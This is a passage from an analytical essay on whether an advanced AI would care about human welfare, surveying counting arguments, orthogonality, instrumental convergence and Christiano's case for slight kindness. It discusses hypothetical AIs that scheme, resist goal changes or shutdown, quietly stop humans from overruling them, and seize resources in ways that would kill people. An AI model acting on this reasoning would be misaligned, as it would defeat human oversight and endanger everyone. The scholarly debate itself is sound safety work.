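But a psychopath is a poor model of an AI, because he still has the rest of the human design, including anger, boredom and often a taste for dominance. People with strong psychopathic traits also tend to say they enjoy treating others callously, which suggests that their social drives are partly reversed and not just weak. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes proposes that one brain circuit produces both compassion and spite, including pleasure in an enemy's suffering. An AI without that circuit would lack the basis for both human kindness and human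 cruelty, so it would be more natural to call it indifferent than to compare it to a very cold human.

### Possible minds and trained minds

All this shows that an AI could lack human social drives. It doesn't show that the AIs people build will lack them, and critics of the objection say the size of the space of possible minds is irrelevant to that question. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* includes a reply from its author that makes a comparison with animals. Of all the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny fraction would produce one with legs. Yet legs are common among intelligent animals, because evolution does not pick DNA at random.

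The best-known version of this criticism is *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024). The paper criticizes an argument by Carlsmith about scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. Carlsmith had argued that a great many goals would lead an AI to scheme, whereas only fairly specific ones would make it behave well sincerely, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer. Anyone who argues that an AI will probably be unkind because most possible minds are unkind is making the same kind of inference.

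Belrose and Pope respond with a parallel argument whose conclusion is false. Ethan Caballero and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers, showing it only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. Almost every rule that gives the right answers for those 992 pairs gives wrong answers for nearly all the rest. Judging by the number of such rules, we would expect the network to fail on new sums, but it learned to add them. Networks that memorize and then fail do exist. Tom Goldstein and colleagues deliberately made some that were almost perfect on their training examples but did no better than chance on new ones. These were close neighbours of a network found by ordinary training, which got 98.5% of new examples right.

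Belrose and Pope say the error lies in the principle of indifference, which assigns the same probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any of them. The result depends on how one lists the possibilities. *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* illustrates this by applying an old puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand to AI. Bertrand imagined an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners touching the circle, and asked how likely a random straight line across the circle, from edge to edge, is to be longer than a side of the triangle. The answer is 1/3 if you choose the line's two ends at random, 1/4 if you choose its midpoint at random inside the circle, and 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at a right angle to the radius. The question has no answer until somebody says how to draw the line, and "a random mind" has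 the same problem. Both priors in the table above have it too. The uniform prior spreads belief evenly over one particular quantity, and a sceptic who chose Beta(1, 99) because most possible minds are unkind would be relying on a counting argument.

Networks learned to generalize, however, because researchers spent decades finding methods that worked, and their eventual success doesn't show that there was never a problem. Researchers can also check a network's addition against known answers, using as many new sums as they like. But developers cannot safely test an AI in the situations where its attitude to people would matter most, such as when it has far more power than humans do. Belrose and Pope themselves list as an open question which learned patterns of behaviour an AI would follow in unfamiliar circumstances.

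They also argue that there may be no hidden goals to count. On their view, an AI learns many habits that different situations trigger, and a "goal" is only a convenient summary of what it does. They imagine a hospital system that generates plans for operations and picks the one that a second program rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Letting it search through more plans would turn up ones that exploit quirks of the second program, such as having staff clean the operating room for ever and never operate. It would not lead the system to blackmail the administrators into cancelling all surgery, even though one might describe its goal as avoiding lawsuits. This is a good reason not to assume that every AI has a slot into which any goal would fit. It gives less reassurance that an AI would be kind, since a patient in that hospital would still go without an operation.

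*Counting arguments in AI safety* takes a position between the two sides, that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further it gets from how developers actually train AIs. One commenter, who found counting arguments more useful, illustrated this with odds that he admitted making up, in which friendliness depends almost entirely on training. He thought a superintelligent network with random settings would almost never be friendly, but he put the chance at about 20% when starting from a model trained on human text, and at perhaps 50% after further training.

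### Whether real minds cluster together

Pope has also criticised the map of minds on his own. Yudkowsky had compared the space of minds to a giant sphere, with all humans in one tiny part of it. Pope replied that real data with many dimensions almost always cluster on thin surfaces, called manifolds, that fill very little of the space around them. He cited a training technique that adjusts a network with about 30 million adjustable numbers in no more than 40 independent directions. He also argued that few ways of learning work well enough to produce a powerful mind. In his view, the brain and the leading AI systems both learn mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement. Because developers also train their models largely on human text, he expected near-future AIs to resemble people much more than the map suggests.

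Another commenter answered that this picture fits quite well with Yudkowsky's. If minds vary in only 40 ways and humans are all alike in 37 of them, people differ from one another in three ways, but AIs could still differ from people in the other 37. Pope responded that the data matter more than the architecture, so training on human material can bring a network close to human values without copying every detail of the brain.

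I think the answer defeats the geometric argument, but not Pope's claim about data. Minds that differ along only a few dimensions can still be far apart, just as two towns on the same road can be on opposite coasts. Whether AIs end up similar to people depends on how training shapes them, which is what Pope's claim is about.

### Whether the rational agent is itself human-like

Critics of the argument from human variety often accuse its supporters of anthropomorphism, or imagining that machines must be like people. The engineer Eric Drexler makes the same accusation against the critics. In a talk that EA Global published as *Reframing Superintelligence* (2018), he recalled that people began thinking about advanced AI when nobody knew what it would look like. The only intelligent systems they knew were actors like themselves, so they abstracted heavily from those and arrived at the rational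 agent, which has a goal and chooses whatever best serves it.

Drexler has since argued that much AI safety research still assumes, without examining it, that any sufficiently capable system will resemble an animal. Each animal has one body, one point of view and one stream of actions, and its ancestors had to survive to reproduce. Developers could arrange intelligence differently. A collection of services that each translate a document or design a component, and then stop, might together be very capable without wanting anything as a whole, in which case the weight w from the start of this report would not describe anything in particular.

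A model based on human beings can still describe machines correctly, so Drexler's history does not refute the rational-agent model. Developers also have a reason to build agents, because customers want systems that will finish long jobs. But his point does weaken the step from "not like us" to "a single-minded pursuer of some strange goal", because single-mindedness, like human kindness, looks like a special case among possible minds.

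### If AIs copy the design

The objection is strongest against the version of the argument that treats humanity as a sample of intelligent minds in general, because one design is too little evidence to say how other designs vary. It is much weaker against the version in which AIs resemble people because they learn from them, since people would then help shape what AIs are like.

The earlier calculation can include the chance that training on human writing passes on the kind tendency of the human design. Suppose, for illustration, that this chance is 50%, and that otherwise the AI is a fresh draw under the sceptical prior, with a 2% chance of being kind. The chance that the AI is kind is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.02, or 51%. If the chance of copying is only 10%, the result is about 12%. The estimate stays close to the chance of copying, and the number of other possible minds makes very little difference.

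## The case that an advanced AI would be indifferent

People who expect indifference think that training would pass on very little of human kindness, even if human writing makes up most of the data. They also have to explain why indifference would be dangerous, since the weather is indifferent to people too and most of them survive it. Their case has four steps:

1. Great intelligence does not by itself make an agent care about people.
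2. Agents with very different final goals have reason to seek some of the same means, such as resources and survival.
3. Training gives an AI a tangle of strange drives, and concern for human welfare is unlikely to be among them.
4. An AI with such drives and enough power would use up what people need to live.

In this scenario, no one wishes people harm. MIRI's FAQ gives an early version of it and quotes Yudkowsky's remark that "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else." The argument depends mostly on the claim about training, because the claim about intelligence establishes only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible, and the claims about means and power describe what one would do if it existed.

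### Intelligence without kindness

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that an agent's intelligence and final goals can vary independently, like the two axes of a graph. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could have any amount of that skill and use it only to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay.

Bostrom argues that an agent might plan superbly without discovering that it ought to be kind. This is his reply to the objection that a sufficiently intelligent agent would discover it. Even if there are moral truths that move everyone who fully understands them, the agent might lack whatever it takes to understand them. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who doesn't care about future pain if it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest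 pain on Wednesday. He may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning.

There are exceptions. A very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to become less intelligent would not stay intelligent for long.

The weak form of the thesis in Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* is that arbitrarily intelligent agents could exist with any kind of goal. The strong form is that creating an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than computing the goal itself, so intelligence doesn't favour some goals over others. The supporting example is an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. The ability to plan how to make paperclips therefore doesn't depend on loving them, and a mind that did love them could use the same ability.

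This is good evidence for the weak thesis, that every pairing of intelligence and goal is possible, but a forecast also requires evidence about how likely each pairing is. If training made the kind pairings a hundred times more likely than the rest put together, the AI would almost certainly be kind, even though the weak thesis could still be true.

*A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* accuses advocates of the orthogonality thesis of defending the modest claim that unfriendly AI is possible, then treating unfriendly AI as likely. Bostrom is fairly careful here, and says in a footnote that the thesis concerns logical possibility and does not imply that every goal would be easy to give an AI. But he also says it is probably easier to build a superintelligence that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare. That was plausible in 2012, when people often pictured programmers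 writing an AI's goal in code, because a short program can define pi but nobody can define welfare. It is much less clear for language models, because it might be quite hard to make a model pretrained on human text care only about pi.

Some people reject even the weaker claim that intelligence and kindness are unrelated in practice. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thinks that anyone who accepts a "practical version" of the thesis can't regard education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment". Education does seem to widen many people's sympathies, but those people had sympathies to begin with, so this is weak evidence of what learning would do to an agent that started with none.

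### Goals that change with intelligence

In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor rejects both strong orthogonality and what she calls the Diagonality Thesis, the opposite view that agents converge on the same final goals as their intelligence increases. Taylor thinks becoming more intelligent changes an agent's goals without making all agents want the same thing.

One of Taylor's reasons is that goals depend on a picture of the world, and smarter agents revise their pictures. A woman who wants above all to save her soul has to work out what she wants if she comes to believe that souls don't exist. Taylor suspects that paperclips seem natural to care about only at around human intelligence. A mind that thought in terms of fundamental physics might find "paperclip" an odd category.

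She also argues that unintelligent agents have inconsistent preferences. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea would pay a little for each swap and end up with the same drink and less money. Smarter agents tend to remove such loops, which means changing some of what they want.

Another argument is that observing an agent's behaviour is not enough to separate its beliefs from its values. Suppose a gardener will pay up to 20 units to protect her roses from frost. She may think frost has a 20% chance and value the roses at 100 units, or think it has a 40% chance and value them at 50. Her expected loss is 20 units in either case. Everyone agrees that learning changes beliefs, and Taylor doubts that the mind has a separate part, containing only values, that learning would leave unchanged. She considers this argument weaker than the one from inconsistency.

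Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are "almost diagonal", though she admits it is unclear what the guess measures. If she is right, highly intelligent agents would want nearly the same things, but she does not claim that those things would be good for people. An agent could learn physics and remove every inconsistency while still giving human welfare no weight. Commenting on the essay, Wei Dai wrote that AI alignment, the effort to give AIs the right goals, matters as much as ever unless all mature superintelligences end up with the same values. Obliqueness is therefore a good objection to strong orthogonality, but it offers people little reassurance. It also gives some reason to doubt that an AI that starts out kind will stay kind as it becomes more intelligent.

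### The same means for different ends

We can predict some of what an agent will do without knowing its final goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some means are useful for so many goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five such means, each with exceptions.

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When it may not |
|---|---|---|
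| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working on its goal | A copy would do the work just as well |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would stop pursuing the present ones | A change of goal would make others trust it |
| Better thinking | It leads to better decisions | Reliable advice is cheaper |
| Better technology | It gets more out of the same materials | Developing it costs more than it is worth |
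| Resources | Most projects need matter and energy | Rivals already hold them |

An agent doesn't need an urge to do any of this. Bostrom points out that nobody would normally say people have a "drive" to fill out their tax returns, but filing them avoids trouble that would interfere with other things they want.

The standard example is an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would want steel, factories, and computers to plan with, and would never have enough of them. It would resist anyone who tried to make it care about staples instead, because then it would make fewer paperclips. A limited goal is safer but doesn't remove the problem. An AI that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might make them and then use any spare resources to check the count repeatedly. Each check would be worth less than the last, so even a slight downside to checking would eventually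 stop it, but if it had spare resources and no other use for them, it would continue.

An indifferent AI could behave well for years. If its goal were to calculate the digits of pi, it would cooperate with people as long as that produced more digits. Once it expected to get more digits by destroying people, Bostrom writes, its behaviour would "instantly take a sinister turn", even though its goal had not changed.

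### How far convergence goes

Something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Gallow uses this example in *Instrumental Divergence* to argue that the instrumental convergence thesis needs a stricter test. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would be more likely to make than if she chose at random. If she wanted only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, she would not seek advanced technology or a better mind, because getting them would delay the milk.

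Gallow finds three biases in Sia's choices. One is towards options that leave less to chance. The value of an uncertain option is an average over many outcomes, so it tends to be middling, whereas a certain outcome may be one she loves. Another is towards options that give her more choices later. If she can take one prize now or wait and choose from four others, the first prize has only a one in five chance of being her favourite, so she waits 80% of the time.

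Finally, she tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make her choose A. Two of the three possible endings involve keeping her desires. If her desires over these endings are random, she keeps them two times out of three.

Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement or resources. A preference for having more choices can work against survival. In one of his games, Sia, an imagined AI, can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she survives. Most of the plans available to her begin with roulette, so random desires will usually make her play. Gallow warns that a bias towards an outcome may not make that outcome likely. People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone says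 either. He concludes that the biases he does find give at best weak support to Bostrom's view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He also gives agents random goals, but measures power by the range of outcomes, including gambles between outcomes, that an agent can bring about. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. If it extends the range in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival roughly fits this description, because a destroyed agent can only do nothing, which a surviving agent could also do. Gallow's roulette game is not a counterexample, because neither choice includes everything the other offers.

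Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can predict every such choice. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, an agent can rule out any one of them and gets one of the other nine at random. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, and the other nine are equally likely. An agent that dreads one outcome and doesn't mind the others should take the first position, where it can rule that outcome out. An agent that cares only about getting one outcome should take the second, where its chance is 25% instead of about 11%. We can't tell which position an agent would choose without knowing something about its goals.

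Nearly absolute power is different because it would help an agent achieve almost any goal. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence predicts more about an AI with a good chance of gaining such power than about one among many rivals, where trying to seize power is risky and uses up resources. He notes that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be "more than enough to worry about".

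Another argument for power-seeking doesn't rely on random goals. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) starts from people's ability to switch an AI off or change its goal. If the AI needs time to achieve its goal and treats that goal as settled, this ability reduces how much it can expect to achieve. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that it would achieve 100 units if people left it alone, but there is a 5% chance that they will stop it before it achieves anything. Its expected total is 95. If it could reduce the chance to 1% by giving up 2 units, it would expect 97, so it would do it. If it had to give up 5 units, it would expect only 94, so it would accept the oversight.

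Clark concedes that this shows which way the incentive points but not how strong it is. An AI might respond by removing people, but it might also obey them, influence them or make itself indispensable, depending on the drawbacks of each option. The argument applies to some friendly AIs, since one that valued human welfare would have no reason to kill people but might still quietly make sure that nobody ever overruled it. It does not apply to an AI that is unsure whether it has the right goal, because that AI has a reason to welcome correction.

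*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) offers another criticism, that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent that gives up a goal no longer has it, so it isn't neglecting any goal that it has. Defenders of instrumental convergence can answer that the agent makes this choice before its goal changes. If it judges its options by their effect on its present goal, it will usually decide against giving up that goal. Whether future AIs will plan this way depends on how people build them rather than on what rationality requires.

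Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, asks what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts can support the thesis. If promoting a goal means raising the chance of achieving it, then whether an action promotes the goal depends on what the action is compared with. A second factory may improve a paperclip maker's prospects compared with doing nothing, but worsen them compared with repairing the first factory. To predict behaviour, we have to compare the agent's actual options, and then the drawbacks that Gallow emphasises matter again.

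### Strange drives from training

The arguments so far don't imply that an AI would give human welfare no weight. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, offer a reason to think it would in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that training keeps whatever drives happen to produce high-scoring behaviour. Many sets of drives could do this in training and then lead to very different behaviour once the AI has new options.

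Their main comparison is with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, but it gave people a collection of drives that used to have that effect, such as a taste for sugar and fat when both were scarce, rather than a simple desire to pass on genes. People now make ice cream, use contraception and sweeten their drinks with sucralose, which has almost no calories. Someone who knew only what natural selection rewarded would have struggled to predict any of this. In the same way, an AI that developers reward for pleasing users might end up wanting things that merely went along with pleased users during training. Once it was powerful, it might prefer a substitute that has little in common with a pleased user, much as people choose sucralose over sugar. It would then not value human welfare for its own sake.

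Small experiments have produced failures of this general kind. Thorstad describes several in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), although he thinks they prove little about advanced AI. In one, an agent learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests. In another, an agent was rewarded for seeing fewer unwatered tomatoes, so it put a bucket over its head. The first example is closer to what Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, because the agent had learned to want something that only accompanied success, whereas the second resulted from a badly chosen reward.

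Thorstad replies that these were very simple systems and that language models understand what people mean. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The model refused, saying that it would want to save lives without creating "unnecessary harm". Defenders of the case for indifference answer that they have always expected a superintelligence to know what people want. They doubt that it would care, and a model can predict what a caring person would say without caring itself. GPT-4o's answer is some evidence against advanced AIs causing disasters by taking instructions too literally. It is weak evidence about what an AI would do if it had the power to act, since the model gave up nothing by refusing a hypothetical request.

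The comparison with evolution has a weakness too. Natural selection could act only on how well whole lives turned out, whereas developers can examine a model's behaviour in detail and change the training data. Some critics think one person's learning over a lifetime is a better comparison. People come to want ice cream by eating and enjoying it, so in that case the learner ends up wanting the thing that was rewarding. Another answer, from Carlsmith, is that an AI with quite alien drives might still be safe. The argument is partly a counting argument, so Belrose and Pope's objection applies to it too.

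### Why indifference could kill people

If training produced a very powerful AI that gave human welfare no weight, it could kill everyone even if it sought resources elsewhere than on Earth. The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so an AI that wanted energy would do better to collect it in space. But if it surrounded the Sun with collectors, forming a Dyson sphere, the Earth would freeze and everyone would die.

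An indifferent AI could use the energy of both the Sun and the Earth. It would act for any net gain, however small, so it would use the energy in the Earth's plants and animals if they contained more than it took to collect. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could keep the Earth warm by leaving a gap that gave up less than a billionth of the Sun's output. An indifferent AI would have no reason to give up even that much, though a slightly kind one might.

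People could also be a threat to a superintelligence. They might be helpless against it, but having built one, they could build another with different goals. Killing them would prevent this, but so would confiscating their computer chips, which a superintelligence could probably do without much trouble. This reason for killing people is therefore weaker than the one about resources.

An advanced AI might keep people for their work, as people keep cows for their milk. Defenders of the case respond that it would have no economic reason to do so if it could turn the same materials into better workers. They give the example of horses. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, after cars and tractors had taken over their work, though people had not turned against horses. Most of the remaining horses are kept because people enjoy having them, which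 is a positive weight.

Unlike people, however, horses could not own property, make contracts or fight back. While an AI still needs people, they could use that time to secure their position. But any agreement they made would protect them only as long as the AI needed them or someone else could enforce it. The comparison with horses therefore depends on the assumption that one AI, or a group acting together, would become far more powerful than everyone else. If power stayed spread out, an indifferent AI might be more like a badly run company, which does real damage but is still constrained by courts and customers. The Dyson sphere scenario also assumes engineering far beyond what people can do today, and nobody knows how quickly a superintelligence could manage it.

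### From seeking power to catastrophe

Thorstad argues that the case for catastrophe confuses three claims: that power would help with most goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. The case depends on the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad could use more money for many purposes, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

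He then examines the best-known mathematical result about power-seeking, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They considered an agent that moves between states, each with a reward, and studied how its best plan changes when the rewards are shuffled among the states. Under most shuffles, the best plan keeps the agent's options open. Shutdown is a state with no way out, so the best plan under most shuffles avoids it.

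Thorstad replies by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent can do things like count sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that the agent does best by going there under most shuffles. Either people have an easy way to make a dangerous AI harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an AI would do. Thorstad finds the second more natural. For example, he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would describe a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one.

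This is a strong objection to deriving catastrophe from instrumental convergence alone. It is weaker against the full case for indifference, because Thorstad would leave the bank alone partly out of concern for other people. An indifferent AI would lack that concern, and a powerful enough one wouldn't fear getting caught. An AI that gave people no weight, had nearly absolute power and wanted as much as possible of something would probably leave them with very little. Gallow's example of a milk-fetching AI suggests that the goal has to be open-ended, but an AI with a messy set of drives would need only one open-ended drive.

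To predict that an advanced AI would be indifferent, one has to argue that training would miss by enough to leave human welfare out of its goals altogether. A smaller error might do little harm. Thorstad points out that an AI that slightly overvalued people drinking green tea would be misaligned, meaning that its goals were not quite the ones people wanted, but it would hardly be a threat. The examples of ice cream and key-collecting agents show that a larger error is conceivable, but not that it is likely for a model trained largely on human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares think people cannot safely wait for better evidence, because the first serious failure with a superintelligence could leave nobody able to try again. That is a reason for caution even if indifference is fairly unlikely, but it is not evidence that an AI would be indifferent.

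## The case that an advanced AI would be friendly, at least slightly

An advanced AI might spare people if it cared even slightly about their welfare for its own sake, because a superintelligence could probably keep everyone alive while giving up very little of what it otherwise wanted. People who expect at least this much goodwill disagree about where it would come from. Some think that a mind that understood enough would see why people matter. Elon Musk has argued that a curious AI would find people too interesting to destroy. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano makes the most careful argument, which is that complicated minds could easily end up with a little concern for weaker beings, as human minds did.

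### Discovering what is right

Moral realists believe that some acts are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks of them. If they are correct, a superintelligence might discover that cruelty is wrong the way it would discover a theorem. On this assumption, *Against Coercion* (2026) gives humans and AIs a "decent chance" of agreeing about morality, but not a certainty, because nobody knows exactly what the moral truths are or how to find them. An AI that was a genuine moral agent and found these truths would follow them whether or not its designers approved. If eating animals turned out to be a serious wrong, for example, it might close every slaughterhouse even if most people objected.

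This argument works only if there are moral truths, the AI discovers them, they favour human welfare, and the AI acts on them. Someone who gave each condition a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would put the chance of all four at 0.7⁴, or about 24%. An AI could still be friendly for some other reason.

Moral truths might support human interests less than people expect. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) warns that even if objective moral facts exist, a superintelligence with far greater moral abilities than ours might adopt goals that seem alien to us. The paper's examples include spreading intelligence and "galactic stabilisation", neither of which obviously requires humans.

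Critics more often doubt that the AI would act on what it found. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask how humanity might reach a very good future. One way is for people to converge on the right moral view and also want to promote what is good. The same two conditions apply to an AI, and human history gives plenty of reason to treat them as separate. Shirō Ishii, for example, was a trained doctor who knew what his experiments did to prisoners and carried them out anyway.

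Some philosophers reply that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong must feel at least some reluctance to do it, so a person who feels none is only repeating other people's words. On this view, moral knowledge is motivating by definition. But as Bostrom pointed out, a very capable AI might lack moral knowledge in this sense.

### Learning values along with knowledge

The systems theorist Francis Heylighen also thinks that intelligence brings values with it, but his argument doesn't assume moral realism. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to language models. He starts from the number of options in any real decision. A chess player with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns faces 30⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10⁸⁸, possible games. No computer could check them all, and life outside chess has many more possibilities, so a working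 mind has to ignore nearly everything and attend to what is relevant.

According to Heylighen, values do this filtering. Animals got their values from evolution, and language models absorb values from human text as they learn facts from it. He thinks a very intelligent model asked to design a paperclip factory might invent new materials but would never propose human flesh as a raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

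A mind with so many options needs some way to narrow its search, but that doesn't mean the filter has to be kind. The chess program Stockfish discards most lines of play and beats every human without any moral training, and a burglar quickly notices an unlocked window. Heylighen thinks the texts that models learn from are very unlikely to contain criminal plans, but crime novels and court records are full of them. His account also fits models that mostly imitate text better than models that developers reward for results, since a reward can make an action likely even if few authors would have written it down. Because he thinks language models have no drives of their own, he comes closer to concluding that they are harmless than that they are friendly.

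Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, lists eight moral principles that a conscious superintelligence might hold towards humans, and gives each a subjective confidence level. He has high confidence in a principle he calls "recurprocity", by which an AI would treat humans well in the hope that a still stronger successor would treat it well in turn. He is equally confident that the AI would put its own needs above those of humans, and that such beings would differ morally more than people do, so the worst might be more malicious than anyone can imagine. He has low confidence that a more conscious being would be more moral, partly because power tends to corrupt, and he does not assume that morality increases with intelligence.

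An indifferent AI could follow "recurprocity" to protect itself if it had some reason to think that its successor would notice how it had treated people and treat it the same way. It would stop once that protection was no longer worth the effort. Another of Van Belle's principles is to err on the side of protecting beings that might be able to suffer. That would help people a great deal, but it appeals only to an agent that already minds causing suffering.

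### Curiosity

Musk said in July 2023, when describing his plans for the AI company xAI, that the safest approach was probably to make an AI as curious and truthful as possible. He argued that a superintelligence would find humanity "much more interesting than not humanity", and probably more interesting than all the planets, moons and asteroids of the solar system combined (Fortune, 2023). He expected an AI that was simply trying to understand the universe to be "pro-humanity", according to a later Fortune article (2023).

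Yudkowsky and Soares answer this argument in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a page on the website of their book. They doubt that a superintelligence would need curiosity to learn about the world, since chess programs win without any desire to win. If it did have something like curiosity, they argue, it would compare people with everything else it could make from the same matter and energy, including new minds designed to be interesting, and not just with asteroids. Whatever its tastes, something else would almost always be likely to interest it more than humans do.

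An AI could also find people fascinating without wishing them well, as butterfly collectors love butterflies but pin them to boards. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that an AI interested in history might preserve human brains, or just keep a record of how people's atoms used to be arranged.

The best version of the curiosity argument is that humanity is irreplaceable. People and other living things carry the results of about four billion years of evolution, and nobody could repeat that history exactly, so a curious AI would have good reason not to destroy them. But this is a reason to record humanity, and the AI would have less reason to preserve people as the record became more complete. Curiosity makes people useful to an AI's other goals but leaves w, the weight it gives to their welfare, at zero.

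### Christiano's case for slight kindness

In an online exchange with Soares in 2023, Christiano, who helped develop the technique of training language models on human ratings, objected to the confident claim that AIs would care so little about people that everyone would die. He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, and thought the world should try hard to prevent a takeover.

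Christiano used "kindness" to mean the share of its resources that an agent would spend on helping weak beings get what they want. Weak beings are those with no power to reward or punish the agent. A farmer is kind in this sense if he tries to find out what his cows want, but not if he would just like them to be prettier. Christiano thinks humanity would give far more than a millionth of its resources to whatever weak beings happened to exist.

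People do seem to spend at least a millionth of their resources on helping animals. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion worth of goods and services a year. A millionth of that is a little over $100 million, and the RSPCA, a single British animal charity, spends more. But people also kill around 80 billion land animals a year for food. This is consistent with Christiano's view, because he claims only that people don't kill animals for arbitrarily small gains, but it shows that slight kindness gives little protection when killing is useful.

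As Christiano understood them, Soares and Yudkowsky were about 90% sure that an AI's kindness would be less than a trillionth. Humans, the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, are at least a million times kinder than that, so he wanted to know why the two men were so confident. Humans are some evidence that kindness is not extremely rare, though one species is a very small sample of mind designs.

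He also argued that an AI with messy motives has many chances to end up with some kindness. Suppose an AI has 1,000 independent drives, each with a one in 1,000 chance of including some concern for weaker beings. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. If each drive has only a one in a million chance, the total falls to about 0.1%. So having many drives helps only if kindness isn't too rare among them. Drives that come from the same training are also unlikely to be independent.

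One objection is that Christiano singles out kindness only because humans happen to be kind. A species that happened to love music might likewise think it natural for any mind to love music. Christiano replied that people also have a practical reason to ask about kindness, since any species about to build a powerful AI would want to know whether the AI would kill it.

Yudkowsky had offered a different reason for treating humans as a special case. He listed around ten circumstances that helped make people kind, such as needing to trade favours, living mostly among allies, and using empathy to predict what others will do. He thought it somewhat unlikely that aliens would share them and almost impossible that AIs would. Christiano concluded instead that if so many separate things can each make a mind a bit kinder, other minds will probably have a few such influences of their own. He pointed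 out that developers train AIs to imitate people, many of whom are kind, and reward the AIs for at least appearing kind.

Most of the items on Yudkowsky's list depend on living for generations among others of roughly equal power. AIs have no such past, and Christiano's reply doesn't address this. It is uncertain whether imitation and reward can have the same effect, but that uncertainty is enough for Christiano's argument, because he was willing to put the chance of slight kindness at 50% or somewhat lower and was arguing against people who put it near zero.

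### What a small weight would buy

An AI that had surrounded the Sun with collectors would give up only about one part in 2.2 billion of its energy by leaving the Earth its sunlight. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky (2024) compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault would refuse, as an indifferent AI would. But Christiano argues that an AI might care slightly about whether people survive. Someone who cared very slightly about a stranger might give them $77 if they had $170 billion, but not if they had only $100.

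Even so, a weight of one millionth does not automatically buy people a millionth of an AI's resources. Suppose that an AI has one unit of resources and gives people a share x. If value rises in direct proportion to resources, the total is

(1 − x) + wx

For each unit that the AI transfers to people, it loses 1 and gains only w, so for any weight w below 1, the best share to give them is zero. Similarly, someone who likes pears a hundred times as much as quinces will buy only pears if the two cost the same, rather than one quince for every hundred pears.

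Now suppose that each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, so that the AI cares less and less about each extra unit. The total is then

ln(1 − x) + w ln x

At the best share x, moving a little more to people gains as much as it loses, so w/x = 1/(1 − x), where w is the weight. This gives x = w/(1 + w), which is almost exactly a millionth when w is a millionth. However, the logarithm is a generous assumption, because it makes leaving people with nothing infinitely bad however small the weight is. Square roots also give diminishing returns but make that loss finite, and the best share is then only about the square of the weight.

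| How value grows with resources | Best share for people | Share if w is one millionth | That share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion | 0 | Nothing | None |
| As the square root | w²/(1 + w²) | About a trillionth | About 1/450 of the sunlight reaching Earth |
| As the logarithm | w/(1 + w) | About a millionth | About 2,200 times the sunlight reaching Earth |

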